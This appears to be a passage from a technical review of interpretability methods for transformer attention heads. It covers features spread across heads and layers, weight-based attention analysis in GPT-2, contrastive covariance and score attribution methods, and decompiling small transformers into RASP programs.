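Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had clear attention patterns. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s or the first place where a repeating pattern in computer code broke off.

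Jermyn and colleagues then trained versions that restricted each feature to a single head. These versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and their features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread attention features over several heads.

They also found signs that features spread over layers. They trained one autoencoder on the values of all heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined to reach the same error. This could be because some features involve both layers. But the residual stream also carries much of the same information past both layers, which could make their values easier to describe together.

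*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a model in which one head mostly attends to the previous token, a familiar behavior. The paper divides the model's weight matrices into subcomponents and writes attention scores as sums of interactions between pairs of them. One pair that favors recent tokens has its largest weights in the previous-token head but also has substantial weights in other heads, so explaining that head alone would miss part of the behavior.

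It is still uncertain how often spreading makes individual heads misleading. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues said they were more confident that features are spread over heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, wrote that they still suspected this but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were looking for a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The transcoder results are compatible with a milder possibility, that several heads do similar things and each can be interpreted on its own.

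If the stronger kind of spreading occurs, one head's map can give the wrong source. Suppose two heads read the same information from each position but write it with opposite signs. The first gives "France" a weight of 0.5 and "is" a weight of 0.4, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Each head gives the rest of its weight to a sink that contributes almost nothing. Together they add 0.4 units from "France" and nothing from "is", because the two contributions from "is" cancel. Neither map shows the cancellation, and averaging the maps would give "is" more weight than "France".

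The opposite problem, where one head has several behaviors, is easier to demonstrate. Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. Its attention map for a single text shows only one of these behaviors.

A head with a recognisable behavior can still have a puzzling attention map, because the relevant feature may have come from another position. Another head that Luger and colleagues studied tends to attend between places that don't belong together. It attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

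### Reading attention from the weights

All these explanations need a particular text. In the first layer of some models, it's possible to work out part of the attention pattern from the trained matrices alone. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* does this for GPT-2, where each state entering the first layer is a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. Leaving out normalisation scales and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and dropping terms that are the same for every position, the score is

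$$s_j = e_n M e_j^\top + p_n M p_j^\top + p_n M e_j^\top + e_n M p_j^\top + b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top$$

Here $M$ combines the query and key matrices, and $b$ comes from the bias in the query. The first term measures the affinity between two tokens, the second measures the affinity between two positions, and the next two mix tokens with positions. The last two terms don't depend on the attending position, so a head with a large $b\,e_j^\top$ for some token will favour that token whatever the model is processing.

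The token affinities make sense in several heads. GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and in one head, "tarian" has a higher affinity for "Liber" than for any other token in the vocabulary. In another, the strongest affinities of "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The paper scores how well each head's affinities identify tokens that belong together, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the 12 heads scores 0.88, but four score below 0.5.

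This approach doesn't extend directly to higher layers, where the states depend on everything the model has already computed from the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) substitutes autoencoder features for those states and calculates the score between every pair of features from the weights. Because a raw score can't show whether a feature would receive more attention than others, the paper applies a softmax across all the features. This is only a simulation, since a feature in a real text competes with those present at the visible positions, not with every feature in the dictionary.

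Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that a person has chosen, such as a category of object. They collect queries $q$ with two kinds of key, one that matches the query on this feature ($k^+$) and one that doesn't ($k^-$), and keep other features the same. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}]$$

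with queries and keys written as columns. Interactions unrelated to the feature cancel in the subtraction. The main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents the feature in its queries and keys, and how many dimensions it uses.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on single heads trained to retrieve an item by two known features. Swapping both features between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less. The method failed to separate the features when they needed more dimensions than the head had. Lee and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where it can measure how much of a score the chosen features leave unexplained but can't discover features that nobody thought to test.

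Chen and colleagues split a head's attention scores among the blocks and heads that wrote to the residual stream, so they don't have to choose features. They measure how much each component's contribution varies across positions, because a contribution that is equal everywhere cancels in the softmax, as the "year" feature does in the invented head. Within layers of Pythia 6.9B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the damage from hiding the component from later attention blocks.

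Their method can also separate influences on the query from influences on the key. In the sentence about Alice and Bob, the heads that suppress the repeated name appeared in every test among the heads that shaped the copying heads' queries, and they typically ranked first. They appeared among the heads that shaped the keys in only 48% of tests. This agrees with the interventions by Kevin Wang and colleagues.

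### Turning a transformer into a program

In very small models, researchers can explain the entire attention pattern. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model with one layer, one head and two-dimensional states to output the most recent even number whenever it reads a plus sign. The model has 12 possible tokens and 8 positions, so all 96 possible queries and 96 possible keys fit in one plot. The queries for the plus sign lie close to the keys for even numbers and far from those for odd numbers. The position embeddings are arranged in order, which lets the model favour the most recent even number.

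In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of explanation. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Their method first rewrites the model as a long program. In the first layer, each head becomes four rules for selecting positions, one for each pairing of the query's token or position with the key's token or position. The method then deletes every part whose removal barely changes the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "key equals query". They accept the program if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

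One model had learned to find the most frequent letter in a string, and its program has three lines. It averages all earlier tokens with equal weight and favours the token with the largest share. No rule for selecting positions remained after the pruning, so any unevenness in the model's attention map was unnecessary for its answers.

The method often succeeded on models that still worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, and failed on models that didn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second group relies on more tangled mechanisms. The method will be hard to scale up, because the unpruned program grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the translation is exact only if fixed linear operations can replace the normalisation steps.

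| Method | What it needs | Largest model in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahajne and Moldwin | Weights | One layer, one head, two dimensions |
| Huang and colleagues | Weights and test inputs | Small GPT-2-style models trained on formal tasks |
| *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* | Weights | GPT-2, first layer only |
| Chen and colleagues | One run per text | Pythia 6.9B |
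| Lee and colleagues | Matched examples of a chosen feature | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Kamath and colleagues | Trained autoencoders and one run per text | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) |

The methods that work on larger models explain individual texts or chosen features, which doesn't necessarily reveal the rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues found this with a head that links the two tokens of a year. For 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", a feature for "776" in the query interacted with one for "1" in the key, as expected. But when they tried other years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the interactions had shown.
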